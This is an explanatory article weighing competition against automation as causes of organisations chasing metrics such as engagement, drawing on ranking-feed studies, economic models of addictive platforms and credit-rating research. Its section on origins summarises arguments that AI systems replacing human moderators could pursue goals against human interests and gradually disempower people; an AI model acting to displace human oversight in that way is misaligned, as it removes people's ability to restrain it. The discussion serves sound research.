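# Competition or Automation: What Made Organisations Pursue Metrics Harder?

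## What is the dispute, and how could the two causes be told apart?

A metric is a number that an organisation tries to raise because it stands in for something harder to measure. Minutes spent in an app stand in for how satisfied people are with it, and clicks on an advertisement for how well the advertisement sells. Metric pursuit is how strongly an organisation directs its decisions at raising such a number, even at the expense of other things. Social media companies, trading firms and advertising networks appear to pursue their metrics far harder than the editors, floor traders and sales departments who did similar work before them. Unlike those predecessors, they rely on automation, meaning that software makes decisions people used to make one by one, and they can also lose users, trades or revenue to rivals very quickly.

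The dispute is about which of these differences matters. If organisations chase numbers because software has replaced people who would have held back, keeping people in the decision chain should restrain them. If they chase numbers because competition forces them to, that remedy will probably fail, since the people in the chain will feel the same pressure. AI developers have a direct interest in the answer because they are competing with one another while automating parts of their own work.

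### A feed ranked by predicted time spent

A familiar example is the feed on a social media app. When someone opens the app, software gathers posts it could show, predicts how this person will respond to each, turns the predictions into a score and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. The simplest version predicts only how long the person will spend on each post. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a paper by academics and platform employees, describes the core of a typical ranking formula as a weighted sum of predicted responses, often with hundreds of further terms and adjustments. These formulas predict engagement, the general name for measured use of a platform, such as time spent, clicks, comments and shares.

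The software can do more when it has more posts to choose from. A person's friends publish a limited number of posts each day, but a recommendation algorithm picks unconnected content, meaning posts from accounts the user does not follow, from an almost unlimited pool. Reason Foundation's *Federal Trade Commission fails to convince judge that Meta monopolizes social media* reports trial evidence that in January 2025 people spent only 17 per cent of their time on Facebook, and 7 per cent of their time on Instagram, looking at posts from friends.

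Better prediction brings more use. In *2026* (2026), a post on what AI had done for its apps, Meta credits ranking improvements in the last quarter of 2025 with a 7 per cent rise in views of unpaid feed and video posts on Facebook. According to PYMNTS's *Meta’s AI Is Delivering but Comes With a Hefty Price Tag*, the recommenders now train on longer records of what each user watches, clicks and skips, and total video time on Facebook grew by more than 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, the largest quarterly gain in four years. These are Meta's own figures, and they measure use, not whether people were glad of the extra time.

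In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan compare the feed to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away. Their model splits the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item, the reflective self has had enough with probability 1 − q. With probability p, however, the item appeals to the impulsive self, who moves on to the next one before the reflective self can decide to leave. Each item is worth v on average to the reflective self until it has had enough, and nothing afterwards. Each item also takes time that the user could have spent on something else worth W, which is subtracted to give the net benefit. Under these assumptions, the average session lasts 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p) items and has an average net benefit of (v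 − W)/(1 − q) − Wp/(1 − p).

Some made-up values show the difficulty. With q = 0.9, v = 1.5, W = 1 and p = 0.5, the user looks at 11 items and gains 4. If the platform finds content with more impulsive pull, raising p to 0.8, the session lengthens to 14 items but the gain falls to 1. If the platform instead finds content that people go on valuing for longer, raising only q, to 0.92, the session lengthens to 13.5 items and the gain rises to 5.25. A platform that records only session length would have trouble telling the harmful change from the good one. With q at 0.9 and p at 0.9, the session would run to 19 items at a net loss of 4, so a user who foresaw this would stay away. This is how the model explains why heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

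Meta's management has conceded something similar. On the earnings call for the first quarter of 2026, it said that its recommendations had so far been based on "statistical patterns" of who engages with what, and that it expected its new models to supply an understanding of what users care about (Meta, 2026). The claim about the new models is a forecast by a company with products to promote, but the description of its recommendations so far is a fair account of a metric standing in for a value.

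People still decide how much the predicted minutes count. The weight on the metric is how much it counts in a decision relative to everything else the decision-maker cares about. Cunningham and colleagues list four levels at which a platform makes such decisions: the headline goals of the company or a team, team goals over six to twelve months, the decision to launch a feature after a trial of a week or two, and the weights inside the ranking formula. The claim that a platform "maximises time spent" may be true of its formula but not of its launch decisions, or the reverse.

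Platforms check progress towards the team goals with holdout experiments, which withhold a feature from a random group of users to measure its effect. Facebook once gave such a group a feed ranked with fewer of the terms that mark down clickbait and other low-quality material. After a month these users were more active on most measures and viewed about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. A manager who judges by the monthly figure will therefore pursue short-run engagement harder than one who can wait longer, even if both have the same long-term goal.

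### Where the dispute comes from

The dispute began with an argument about advanced AI, not social media. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022), a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the likely effects of advanced AI, listed objections to the standard case that superhuman AI threatens human survival. One objection repeats that case with "corporation" in place of "AI system". Corporations pursue goals because goal-directed behaviour is profitable, nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals humanity would want them to have, and they can do things far beyond any individual. If the original argument were sound, the revised one should show that corporations will probably ruin the future, and hardly anyone believes that. People instead observe large, capable, power-seeking organisations whose harms remain, in Grace's words, "under control", at least for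 some definition of the phrase.

Grace anticipated the replies that corporations consist of people, who can rein them in somewhat, and that corporations may not be clever or coherent enough. She argued that anyone who relies on such a difference must write it into the argument, so that the argument applies to AI and not to corporations.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, gave reasons to think a corporation's power is limited. A corporation contains a small fraction of humanity and has no clear way of becoming more powerful than the rest. Its members only partly share its aims and are hard to coordinate. Jenner and Treutlein accepted that economic incentives could lead to very bad outcomes in the long run, through races to the bottom, but they expected this to happen much more slowly than AI gains in capability. Their reply covers how powerful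 an organisation can become, but not how single-mindedly it will pursue a metric with the power it has.

The usual reply to Grace on that narrower point is that firms behave tolerably because people run them. The best list of the mechanisms is in *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment. An executive may pass up a profit for fear of personal legal liability, or because of other concerns in life. Staff will balk at some instructions. The people who take the greatest legal risks in a crime that benefits the firm would not receive all of the gain, so they have less reason to take those risks. "Human moderation", as used below, covers all of this: people in the decision chain give weight to things the metric leaves out, or veto options that score well.

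Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the idea from firms to economies, cultures and states. They argue that these systems serve human interests tolerably well partly because they cannot function without human labour and thought, and that this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. For example, they say that recommendation algorithms and A/B testing (showing different versions to different users and keeping the one that does best) have already made content more addictive. On this view, Grace's reassurance holds for organisations made of people but stops holding as software replaces them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume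 uninterrupted progress in AI. The claim about organisations does not need that assumption, since software already ranks feeds and places trades.

The counter-reply is that the organisations in question also faced fiercer rivals. Facebook had strong competitors as its feed became more automated; Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* quotes the judge's finding that TikTok and YouTube "compete fiercely" with Meta. Arbital's account of human restraint could also support the competition explanation. It notes that corporations sometimes act as if their executives were lazy in the face of competition, and executives can only be lazy for long in a firm with slack, meaning enough spare profit or security to do less than it could on a metric. Perhaps the human-run firms of the past were moderate because they had slack.

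Kulveit and colleagues combine the two explanations. They expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind firms that hand control to AI, so in their account competition removes the moderators. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells several stories based on the same idea. Companies automate their managers first in one version and their engineers first in another, and in a third the banks automate along with everyone else. The ending is the same each time, because companies that automate slowly lose to those that automate fast. The essay offers two descriptions of the disaster. One attributes it to the combined behaviour of many agents, and suggests giving every agent a strong preference against harming people. The other attributes it to competitive pressure, and suggests reducing that pressure. The essay treats the two descriptions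 as complementary, like chemistry and biology.

That is reasonable for a story in which automation and rivalry always arrive together, but it does not help someone who has to decide which to restrain. That person needs to know what each does without the other, and whether rivalry makes organisations pursue metrics harder only by speeding up automation or would have had much the same effect on an organisation made up of people.

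### What automation changes and what rivalry changes

Automation has two effects that the dispute tends to treat as one. It can raise search power, the number of options an organisation can generate and compare before it picks one. An editor can weigh a few dozen stories for a front page, while a ranking system scores a fresh set of posts for every reader. Automation can also remove human moderation, because the software uses only what its formula contains. Either effect can occur alone. A tool that gives an editor a longer list of good stories raises search power but keeps the editor's judgement. A standing order to lead with whatever story sold most copies last week removes that judgement without any software. Engineers can also write some moderation into the formula, as Facebook's did with the terms against clickbait.

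Rivalry is said to work by changing managers' priorities. It is the degree to which an organisation loses users, trades or revenue when a competitor does better on the metric. Where rivalry is strong, a manager who sacrifices some minutes of use for users' satisfaction may lose those minutes to another app, and so puts more weight on minutes. Much of what each firm gains this way is business stealing, meaning that it improves on the metric by taking from rivals without enlarging the total. In a passage on where AI could greatly outperform people, Grace notes that extra performance is always useful in such contests because what counts is being better than the opponent, yet if all sides invest, nobody ends up better off than before.

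A hypothetical calculation, made for this reference, shows why these effects need separating. An organisation must pick one of n options. Each option has a score on the metric and a score for value, which the metric is supposed to stand for. Both scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between them is −0.5, so options that do well on the metric tend to do badly on value. The organisation picks the option with the highest w × metric + (1 − w) × value, where w is the weight on the metric.

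| Weight on the metric (w) | Options compared (n) | Average metric of the pick | Average value of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.53 | −0.63 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 3.22 | −1.33 |

The expected metric or value of the pick equals the average highest draw from a standard normal distribution multiplied by the correlation between that quantity and the combined score. The highest of 10 draws averages 1.54, and the highest of 1,000 averages 3.24. At w = 0.5, the correlation is 0.5 for both the metric and value. At w = 0.9, it is 0.99 for the metric and −0.41 for value.

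An organisation with balanced weights that goes from 10 options to 1,000 therefore improves both the metric and value, and its users should welcome the software. If the organisation has w = 0.9, each improvement in its search harms its users further. The dividing line is at w = 2/3, where more search raises the metric and leaves value at zero. (For a negative correlation ρ, the line is at 1/(1 − ρ). With a correlation of zero or above, more search never lowers value, whatever the weight.) Because the effect of search power depends on the weight, the question is what raised the weight. Rivals may have raised it, or it may have risen because people who cared about other things left.

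The choice of −0.5 is arbitrary, but a negative correlation is plausible. Many of the industry participants whom Cunningham and colleagues consulted had found negative relations between measures of quality and predicted engagement, some of them large, and several thought the relation was stronger for political and health content. However, two studies found a higher share of low-quality posts in chronological feeds than in ranked ones. The ranked feeds in both studies also used measures of quality, so their designers had kept some weight on value.

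Starting from the table's top row, a hundredfold increase in search raises the metric from 0.77 to 1.62, while raising the weight to 0.9 with no extra search raises it to 1.53. Someone who saw only the metric could barely tell these changes apart, though value rises to 1.62 with the extra search and falls to −0.63 with the higher weight. A jump in a company's figures for time spent is therefore poor evidence that the weight changed. Better evidence would be a sacrifice the organisation made, such as dropping a quality rule or approving a launch despite bad survey results.

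The harm also can't be divided into fixed shares for each cause. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces value by 1.40 units when the organisation compares 10 options and by 2.95 units when it compares 1,000. If real organisations behave similarly, rivalry harms users more in an automated organisation than in one run by people, and a question such as "was it 60 per cent rivalry?" has no good answer. Evidence can still show which change came from which cause, and whether the harm would have followed if one of them had been missing.

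### Four tests

The two explanations predict different outcomes in four kinds of case. The table shows what each explanation predicts in its pure form. "Lost moderation" is the view that the weight on metrics rose because software replaced people.

| Case | Lost moderation predicts | Rivalry predicts |
|---|---|---|
| People under strong rivalry | People hold back even when it costs them business | People chase the metric hard and give up value for it |
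| Automation under weak rivalry | The weight rises once software decides | The metric may rise through better search, but the weight stays put |
| A rival's arrival | No change unless the organisation also automates | The weight rises soon afterwards, most of all where the rival takes most |
| A rival's removal | The weight stays high, since the software remains | The weight falls as slack returns |

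The simplest cases to examine are people under strong competition, because competitive markets existed long before algorithms. If editors, brokers or salespeople pursued a metric at the public's expense whenever a competitor pressed them, then human moderation does little when it is needed. Automation could still add to the effect, because software may go further than people do under the same pressure.

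Testing automation under weak rivalry requires an organisation that was secure from competitors when it handed decisions to software and stayed secure afterwards. As in the numerical example, the metric will almost certainly go up, because better search raises it whatever weight the organisation gives it. The rise alone is therefore not evidence for the lost-moderation view, and its supporters need to show that the organisation began to sacrifice things its staff had previously protected. The staff's intentions also matter. If managers at a secure firm chose a formula that counted only minutes, the weight on minutes was already high before the software ran.

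Firms usually respond to a new competitor by buying more automation, so a rival's arrival is rarely close to a natural experiment. The order of events in company records can help separate the two causes, for instance when managers rewrite team goals months before engineers deliver a new ranking system. A comparison with countries or products that the rival did not reach can also help. If a firm responds only by automating, and puts more weight on its metrics only after that, it fits the chain that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which competition is the indirect cause and the loss of moderation is the direct one.

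When a competitor disappears through a ban, a merger or a business failure, the result can do more to support the rivalry explanation than to refute it. If the surviving company pursues its metrics less hard while its software stays in place, that is strong evidence for rivalry. If it carries on as before, the result is ambiguous, because habits and pay schemes outlast the competitor who prompted them, and users who lose one app may go to a third company instead of returning to the survivor.

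### A third candidate

Some organisations may pursue a metric hard for reasons that don't depend on rivals or software. One is the business model. A platform that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer, and this would be true even of a monopolist whose staff chose every post by hand. Kleinberg and colleagues call this kind of explanation, in which the platform profits at its users' expense, the natural one for unsatisfying apps. Another reason is internal incentives. If a team's half-year goal is a rise in daily users, measured against a holdout group, its members have reason to chase that number even if the company has no serious competitor. Salespeople on commission have long worked under similar goals.

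Kleinberg and colleagues argue that bad incentives are not needed either. The host who refills the bowl means well. Similarly, a platform that sincerely wants happy users, and infers what they want from what they do, can mistakenly put nearly all its weight on engagement. This possibility belongs with the third candidate because it also requires no rival, and a human host can make the error as easily as a program.

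The third candidate, incentives, can confound each of the four tests. A study of salespeople in a competitive market may pick up the effect of their commissions. A platform secure from competition that automates and then drops its quality rules may have done so because it had just begun to sell advertisements. Rivalry can also work through incentives. If a board ties bonuses to minutes because it fears a competitor, the bonuses are part of the effect of rivalry and should not count as a separate cause. To isolate incentives, researchers can compare organisations that have the same rivals and software but earn money or pay staff differently, such as a subscription service and an advertising-funded one. They could also study an organisation that changed its pay or pricing while its rivals and software stayed the same.

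## Does economic theory say that competition makes firms pursue a metric harder?

In economic theory, competition can make firms pursue a metric harder, but it doesn't always. An older argument holds that competition makes firms pursue profit harder, which should carry over to any metric that brings in profit. In recent models of social media platforms, competition can have either this effect or the opposite one. Much depends on how much spare time users have and on whether they notice when a feed is bad for them.

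### The quiet life

In a 1935 survey of the theory of monopoly, the economist John Hicks wrote that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life." He thought monopolists were more likely to use their position to avoid the effort of maximising profit than to get as close to the maximum as they could. On this view, a monopoly gives managers room to care about things other than profit, and competition takes that room away.

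Armen Alchian reached a similar conclusion in "Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory" (1950) without assuming that managers respond to pressure. Firms face too much uncertainty to know which choice would maximise profit, so they guess and imitate. Profitable firms survive and others copy them, while loss-making firms disappear. A market can therefore fill up with firms that behave as if they pursued profit hard, without any manager changing their mind. However, a firm needs only a positive profit to survive, not the maximum, so a firm with a comfortable margin can stay moderate for years. Selection also depends on profit rather than minutes of use, so it would work against a platform that chased minutes until its users left.

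Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan tested the idea in "Enjoying the Quiet Life?" (2003). From the mid-1980s, many American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder for companies incorporated there. Companies often own plants outside the state where they are incorporated, so Bertrand and Mullainathan could compare plants in the same place whose owners had different legal protection. Where the laws protected managers, wages rose, especially for white-collar staff. Companies closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and productivity and profitability fell.

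This is good evidence that secure managers pursue profit less hard, but their security came from weaker shareholders rather than weaker competitors. Xavier Giroud and Holger Mueller provided some evidence on competition in "Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?" (2010). They found that the same laws reduced performance in industries with little competition but had no significant effect in competitive ones, so competition apparently kept managers working when the threat of takeover had gone.

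The managers in these two studies used their slack to pay staff more and avoid upheaval, and neither study was about benefits to customers. Slack leads to human moderation only if someone in charge wants to protect users. A social media monopolist might likewise spend its slack on salaries and leave a harmful feed as it was.

The newer models leave this question out because they assume that every platform cares only about attention or the revenue it brings, so platforms have no scruples for competition to override. They also assume that a platform makes the same choice whether software or staff make the decision. These assumptions make the models useful for isolating the effect of competition.

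### Taking minutes from a rival

Ichihashi and Kim (2022), in *Addictive Platforms*, a working paper later published in *Management Science*, study platforms that are free to use and earn money from attention. Each platform first chooses d, how addictive to make its service. A user sees these choices, decides which platforms to join and then divides her time among them. A higher d makes a platform less worth joining, because it lowers the utility she gets from any given amount of time there. It also raises the marginal utility of attention, the benefit of one more minute once she has joined. Intrusive notifications might have both effects, making an app more annoying to own and harder to put down. The user has at most A units of attention, and giving a unit to a platform means giving up another use of it.

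A platform that chooses a higher d gives up quality to gain minutes, which is the simplest form of metric pursuit. In the paper's example, a user who spends time a on a platform gets a utility of 1 − e^−(a − d), and each unit of time has a cost of 0.5. The following cases use these functions.

Suppose the user has only 0.5 units of attention and there is one platform. Even at d = 0 she would like to spend 0.69 units on it, so she spends all she has. The monopolist can't get any more attention from her, so it has no reason to raise d.

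With a second platform, each gets 0.25 units if both set d = 0. If one raises d to 0.05, the user moves time to it until another minute is worth the same on both, and the split becomes 0.275 to 0.225. The more addictive platform gains 10 per cent, all of it through business stealing. When the other platform also raises d to 0.05, the split returns to 0.25 each and the user is worse off. The platforms stop at a d of about 0.05, because one that went further would lose her altogether.

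When the user has one full unit of attention, the comparison reverses. She would not give all of it to a platform with d = 0, so a monopolist raises d to keep her longer, until she is indifferent between joining and staying away. Two competing platforms can't raise d as far, because a user is more willing to leave one when she can spend the time on the other.

| Attention available (A) | d with one platform | d with two platforms | User's net gain, one platform | User's net gain, two platforms |
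|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, competition starts to benefit the user when A passes about 0.81. By A = 2 she has so much time that joining one platform no longer affects what she does on the other, and each platform behaves like a monopolist. More generally, Ichihashi and Kim prove that competition raises d when attention is scarce enough, and lowers it or leaves it unchanged when attention is plentiful. They prove no general result for the range in between.

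They also compare competing platforms with the same platforms under common control, which removes the benefit of a wider choice of services from the comparison, and find a similar pattern. Under a further technical condition, adding enough platforms makes competition harmful however much attention the user has, because more services compete for the same hours.

The result for scarce attention depends on how the monopolist chooses between equally profitable levels of d. With A = 0.5, it earns the same at d = 0 as at a somewhat higher d, since the user gives it all her attention either way. The model assumes that the monopolist then chooses the level that is best for her. If it chose the worst, competition would benefit her even when attention was scarce. This assumption is a weak basis for the result, but Ichihashi and Kim show that it becomes unnecessary if raising d costs money, because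 the monopolist then keeps d low to save the expense. Since recommendation systems need engineers and computers, this version is closer to real platforms.

### Why platforms might welcome a limit

When raising d is costly, competing platforms can harm themselves as well as their users. Each platform pays for more addictive features to take minutes from the others, but the others do the same, so much of the gain cancels out. Ichihashi and Kim prove that, if the cost is high enough, every platform would earn more under a common cap on d. The cap would also help users, but no platform would adopt one alone.

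But if addictive features are cheap and attention is plentiful, platforms acting together would choose a higher d than competitors do, so they would not want a cap that protected users. By making addictive design cheaper, automation could therefore move a market from one where competition makes matters worse to one where users' main protection is their ability to go elsewhere. Ichihashi and Kim do not study automation, but this follows from their result on costs.

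A limit on users' time has a different effect from a cap on d. With one platform, a legal limit equal to the time a user would spend at d = 0 removes every reason to raise d. With two or more, the platforms still compete over how she divides the permitted hours. In the model, no user sets her own limit, because one person's limit is too small to change how a platform designs its service, though all users might gain if everyone set one.

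Charging a price changes the outcome much more. If platforms earn money only from a joining fee, which does not depend on time spent, they all set d at zero, because raising it would reduce what people were willing to pay. Rivalry is as strong as before, but the platforms compete on price and quality instead of time spent. In this model, rivalry makes platforms pursue attention only because they sell attention, so the business model is part of the cause and not merely an alternative explanation.

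But users can be worse off when platforms charge fees. With A = 0.5, two fee-charging platforms leave the user with a net gain of 0.095, compared with 0.11 from two free and slightly addictive ones. This is because addictive services are closer substitutes at the margin. A user who drops one gets more from spending the freed time on the other, so each has to offer her more to keep her. Real subscription companies may also care about hours of use, because customers who seldom open an app tend to cancel. The model doesn't capture this because it has no renewals.

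A paid service also cannot always attract users. In *If It's Enraging, it is Engaging*, Bhargava (2023) compares a free platform funded by attention with one that charges a fee and avoids addictive design. The paid platform can compete under standard conditions, but it has serious difficulty when users join a service because other people are already there. That condition fits social networks better than video services.

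### How well the model fits real feeds

Ichihashi and Kim assume that people can use several platforms at once, which is realistic and matters to the result. If each user could join only one platform, rival platforms would all set d = 0 to attract her, and there would be no shared hours to compete for.

It is harder to know whether attention is scarce in the sense the model requires. That depends on whether addictive features increase people's total time on all apps or mainly move time between them. A rise in viewing on one app doesn't show which is happening, because the extra minutes may have come from another app or from sleep. Both probably happen, in proportions that vary with people's age and how many apps they already use.

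The model also assumes, more doubtfully, that users see d before joining and stay away if the service is not worth it. In one version of Ichihashi and Kim's model, a far-sighted self decides whether to join and a short-sighted self decides how long to stay, much like the two selves in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the feed. But many people install an app first and find out only later that they can't stop scrolling.

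### Users who do not notice the harm

*Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) replaces this well-informed user with two kinds of people. Rational users consider the harm a feed does them when they choose a platform, and naive users ignore it. An incumbent and an entrant each choose h, the share of harmful content in the feed, meaning content that keeps people on the platform longer but makes them worse off. If both platforms had the same h, everybody would prefer the incumbent.

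In this model, more harmful content gets every platform more time from each user who stays, but too much of it drives rational users away. A monopolist has two sensible options. It can fill the feed with harmful content and keep only the naive users, or it can choose the highest h that rational users will tolerate and keep everyone.

In one of the paper's examples, a user spends 8 units of time on the incumbent if its feed is entirely harmful. When the incumbent is a monopolist, rational users accept a feed that is up to 70 per cent harmful, and at that level a user spends 7.4 units. When there is an entrant, the incumbent must cut the harmful share to 46 per cent to be sure of keeping rational users, and time per user falls to 6.9 units.

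If 10 per cent of users are rational, an entirely harmful feed earns the incumbent 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 units per potential user. That is less than 7.4, so a monopolist moderates its feed, but more than 6.9, so an incumbent facing an entrant usually gives up on rational users and exploits the rest. If only 5 per cent are rational, the harmful feed earns 7.6 and is the better choice with or without an entrant. If 20 per cent are rational, it earns 6.4, and the incumbent prefers to compete for them.

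| Rational users | Harmful share of incumbent's feed, monopoly | Harmful share, with entrant | Average user welfare, monopoly | Average user welfare, with entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 100% | −3.8 | −3.8 |
| 10% | 70% | 98% on average | 0 | −3.4 |
| 20% | 70% | 46% | 0 | 3.25 |

(Welfare of 0 is what people get from using no platform. In the middle row, the platforms vary h at random so that the other can't predict it, hence the average.)

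Competition therefore leaves welfare unchanged when few users are rational, lowers it when somewhat more are, and raises it when many are. Banchio and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for any incumbent with a strong enough advantage. In the example, competition lowers welfare when about 8 to 14 per cent of users are rational, but these figures depend on made-up parameters, and the paper does not estimate the share of rational users on any real platform.

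In the model, the incumbent's content can also get worse as people leave, because those who leave are the ones who had kept it from adding more harmful content. With only naive users left, the incumbent loses nothing by filling the feed with such content. The people who moved then have no decent alternative to the entrant, so it too can add harmful content until they are barely better off than with no platform at all. Banchio and colleagues prove that, for a given set of users and platforms, average welfare is always higher when everyone stays with the incumbent than when some people join the entrant.

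An entrant can therefore help users by threatening to take them from the incumbent, but harm them if it succeeds. In another of the paper's examples, improving a weak entrant's service makes the incumbent show less harmful content. Once the entrant is good enough, keeping rational users becomes too expensive for the incumbent, so it abandons them. Harmful content then jumps on both platforms, and further improvements to the entrant make things worse.

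This is a second way rivalry could raise metric pursuit. It can work even if users don't divide their time, but it requires the incumbent to have an advantage. If the platforms are equal and enough users are rational, there is an equilibrium in which neither shows any harmful content. An entrant with a better recommendation system than the incumbent would not fit the main model well. Banchio and colleagues suggest that Instagram and TikTok, with their young users and fierce competition for engagement, may be a case where reducing the incumbent's advantage need not help. They offer this as an illustration, and it can't be more than that without a measure of how many users respond to harmful content.

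### Other reasons competition may fail to discipline a platform

An incumbent's advantage can come from its users' data. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) models two platforms whose algorithms learn what to recommend from their users. With a single user, competition forces both platforms to offer the best algorithm available. When there are many users, a platform that has attracted most of them can use its extra data to make up for a worse algorithm. The quality users receive may then settle anywhere between what the best algorithm could achieve with one person's data and what it could achieve with everybody's. This is close to Hicks's quiet life, with data as the source of slack, and it implies that the number of competing apps is a poor measure of the competitive pressure each one faces.

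Requiring the two platforms to share data does not fully solve the problem. An algorithm can learn from experimental recommendations only after some users have seen them, and each user would prefer that other users do so. Competition for users therefore pushes platforms to experiment too little.

A rival may also lead a platform to treat its users better. In *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement*, Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024) consider a single app that chooses between content that earns more now and content that leaves users more satisfied. Dissatisfied users leave and may return later. If they become less likely to return, for instance because they have switched to a more addictive app, the app loses more revenue from each departure. Its best response can then be to give up some immediate revenue to keep users more satisfied. This effect is not guaranteed,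 and it depends on managers looking far enough ahead.

### Competition within a platform

Even on a platform with no rivals, creators can compete heavily for places in the feed. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models a single platform with at least two creators. Each creator decides how much to invest in quality, which users like, and how many gaming tricks (such as sensational headlines) to use, which users dislike. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less investment. The platform shows each user the item that scores highest on engagement, unless it is so bad that the user would skip it.

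In the simplest case, tricks are free, all users are alike and an item with neither quality nor tricks is worth 1 to them. When the platform ranks by engagement, creators competing for the top place keep adding tricks until users are only just willing to look, so users get a benefit of 0. If the platform picked items at random, neither quality nor tricks would win a creator more views, so everyone would post the basic item and users would get 1. Ranking by engagement is worse for users here than random selection because it makes creators compete by adding tricks.

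Immorlica and colleagues prove that this holds for users with the same tolerance for tricks whenever the basic item is worth something to them, including when tricks are costly. With two kinds of user, either method can do better. Real creators have motives other than views, so a random feed would probably contain some good work that the model leaves out. But the model also assumes that people skip anything that would make them worse off. In reality, people who can't judge an item until they have watched it could do worse than 0.

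The contest can even reduce the engagement the platform wanted. When users differ widely in how many tricks they will put up with, each creator aims at one group, can win only a small audience, and so invests little in quality. A platform would then get more engagement by ranking on quality, but this is harder because it must estimate quality, whereas it can observe clicks directly.

The model predicts that creators who use more tricks also invest more in quality, because they must compensate users for the annoyance. Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in survey data from 1,730 Twitter users, treating an angry tone as the trick and the number of "favourites" as quality. The two were positively but weakly correlated, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This gives the prediction little support, since anger may attract favourites by itself.

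The clickbait model makes it harder to study automation where firms face little competition. Suppose a platform with no serious competitors begins ranking by engagement and its content deteriorates. This may have happened because creators learned what the formula rewards, even if managers have not changed the metric's weight since and the software has kept all its quality rules. A newspaper editor who paid freelancers by the number of readers would start a similar contest, so software is not essential, but it lets a platform run the contest among millions of people.

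Competition between platforms could soon take the same form. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical market in which each user has an AI agent that asks several platforms for recommendations and picks among them, mostly by how relevant each platform claims its item to be. If the agent never checks these claims, one equilibrium is for every platform to claim maximum relevance, because none can gain by being more honest alone. The agent then chooses at random, so the user gets the average of what the platforms offer, which may be worse than staying with one good platform.

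Agents that compare each claim with what the user received can restore some of the benefit, but they learn only about the items the user consumes, and the experience they need grows in proportion to the number of platforms. In simulated markets, this checking eventually made users better off than with their original platform. In tests based on Amazon data, it corrected some of the exaggeration, but the average user still did worse than before.

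## Did rivalry make people chase metrics when no algorithm was involved?

The models of platforms assume that firms have no scruples. Economists have studied whether people who do have scruples resist pressure from competitors, using evidence from credit analysts, garage mechanics and transplant doctors. Each group produced a measurement that others relied on, and could distort it to win business or, in the doctors' case, to obtain livers for their patients. People made these decisions, so a strong response to rivals would count against the lost-moderation view in the first of the four tests set out earlier.

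### Credit ratings after Fitch grew

A credit rating is a grade, from AAA down to D, for how likely a borrower is to repay. A company that issues bonds pays an agency to rate them, and investors use the ratings for free. The company wants a high grade because it makes borrowing cheaper, while investors want an accurate one. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated this business. Fitch, a much smaller agency, then grew through new investment and mergers. In the median industry, it issued fewer than a tenth of corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third in 2007.

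*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses Fitch's uneven growth across industries to measure the effect of rivalry. Between the first and second halves of the 1995 to 2006 study period, Fitch's average share rose from 17 to 42 per cent in real estate but only from 12 to 15 per cent in air, sea and road transport and pipelines. Where Fitch's share rose by 14 percentage points, the older agencies' ratings rose by the equivalent of one notch, for example from A− to A, for about one company in five. When the paper compared each company only with itself and allowed for changes in its accounts, the figure fell to about one in nine, and the result was only weakly significant.

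Ratings explained bond yields and predicted default less well where Fitch was strong, which suggests that the higher grades did not simply reflect healthier companies. In one estimate, companies that S&P graded as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it graded as sound, but only 2.2 times as likely where Fitch had a high share.

Becker and Milbourn favour the explanation that competition made a good reputation less valuable. An agency that inflates ratings gains a customer now but may not lose credibility until much later, because many bonds are first rated ten or twenty years before they mature. Secure agencies had large future profits to protect, but Fitch's growth reduced those profits. This resembles the argument that slack permits moderation, except that here the agencies had a commercial reason to be accurate. The result therefore shows only that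 the presence of conscientious analysts did not keep the ratings accurate, not that those analysts gave way.

The main weakness is that Fitch did not grow at random. It might have grown most where the older agencies were already careless, or where companies were hard to assess. Becker and Milbourn found no link between Fitch's share and an industry's profits or demand for debt, and where Fitch was strong, accounting figures predicted default as well as before. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings. They concluded that competition had not inflated ratings.

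Studies of other ratings don't settle the disagreement. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, finds that S&P and Moody's gave higher grades after Fitch gained share but lower ones after another competitor, DBRS, did. Becker and Milbourn themselves cite a study in which S&P's entry improved the rating of insurance companies, and another in which competition had good effects among equity analysts. Investors pay equity analysts indirectly, and an analyst's short-term forecasts soon prove right or wrong. Rivalry may reduce accuracy mainly when the customer dislikes accurate answers and mistakes take years to be discovered.

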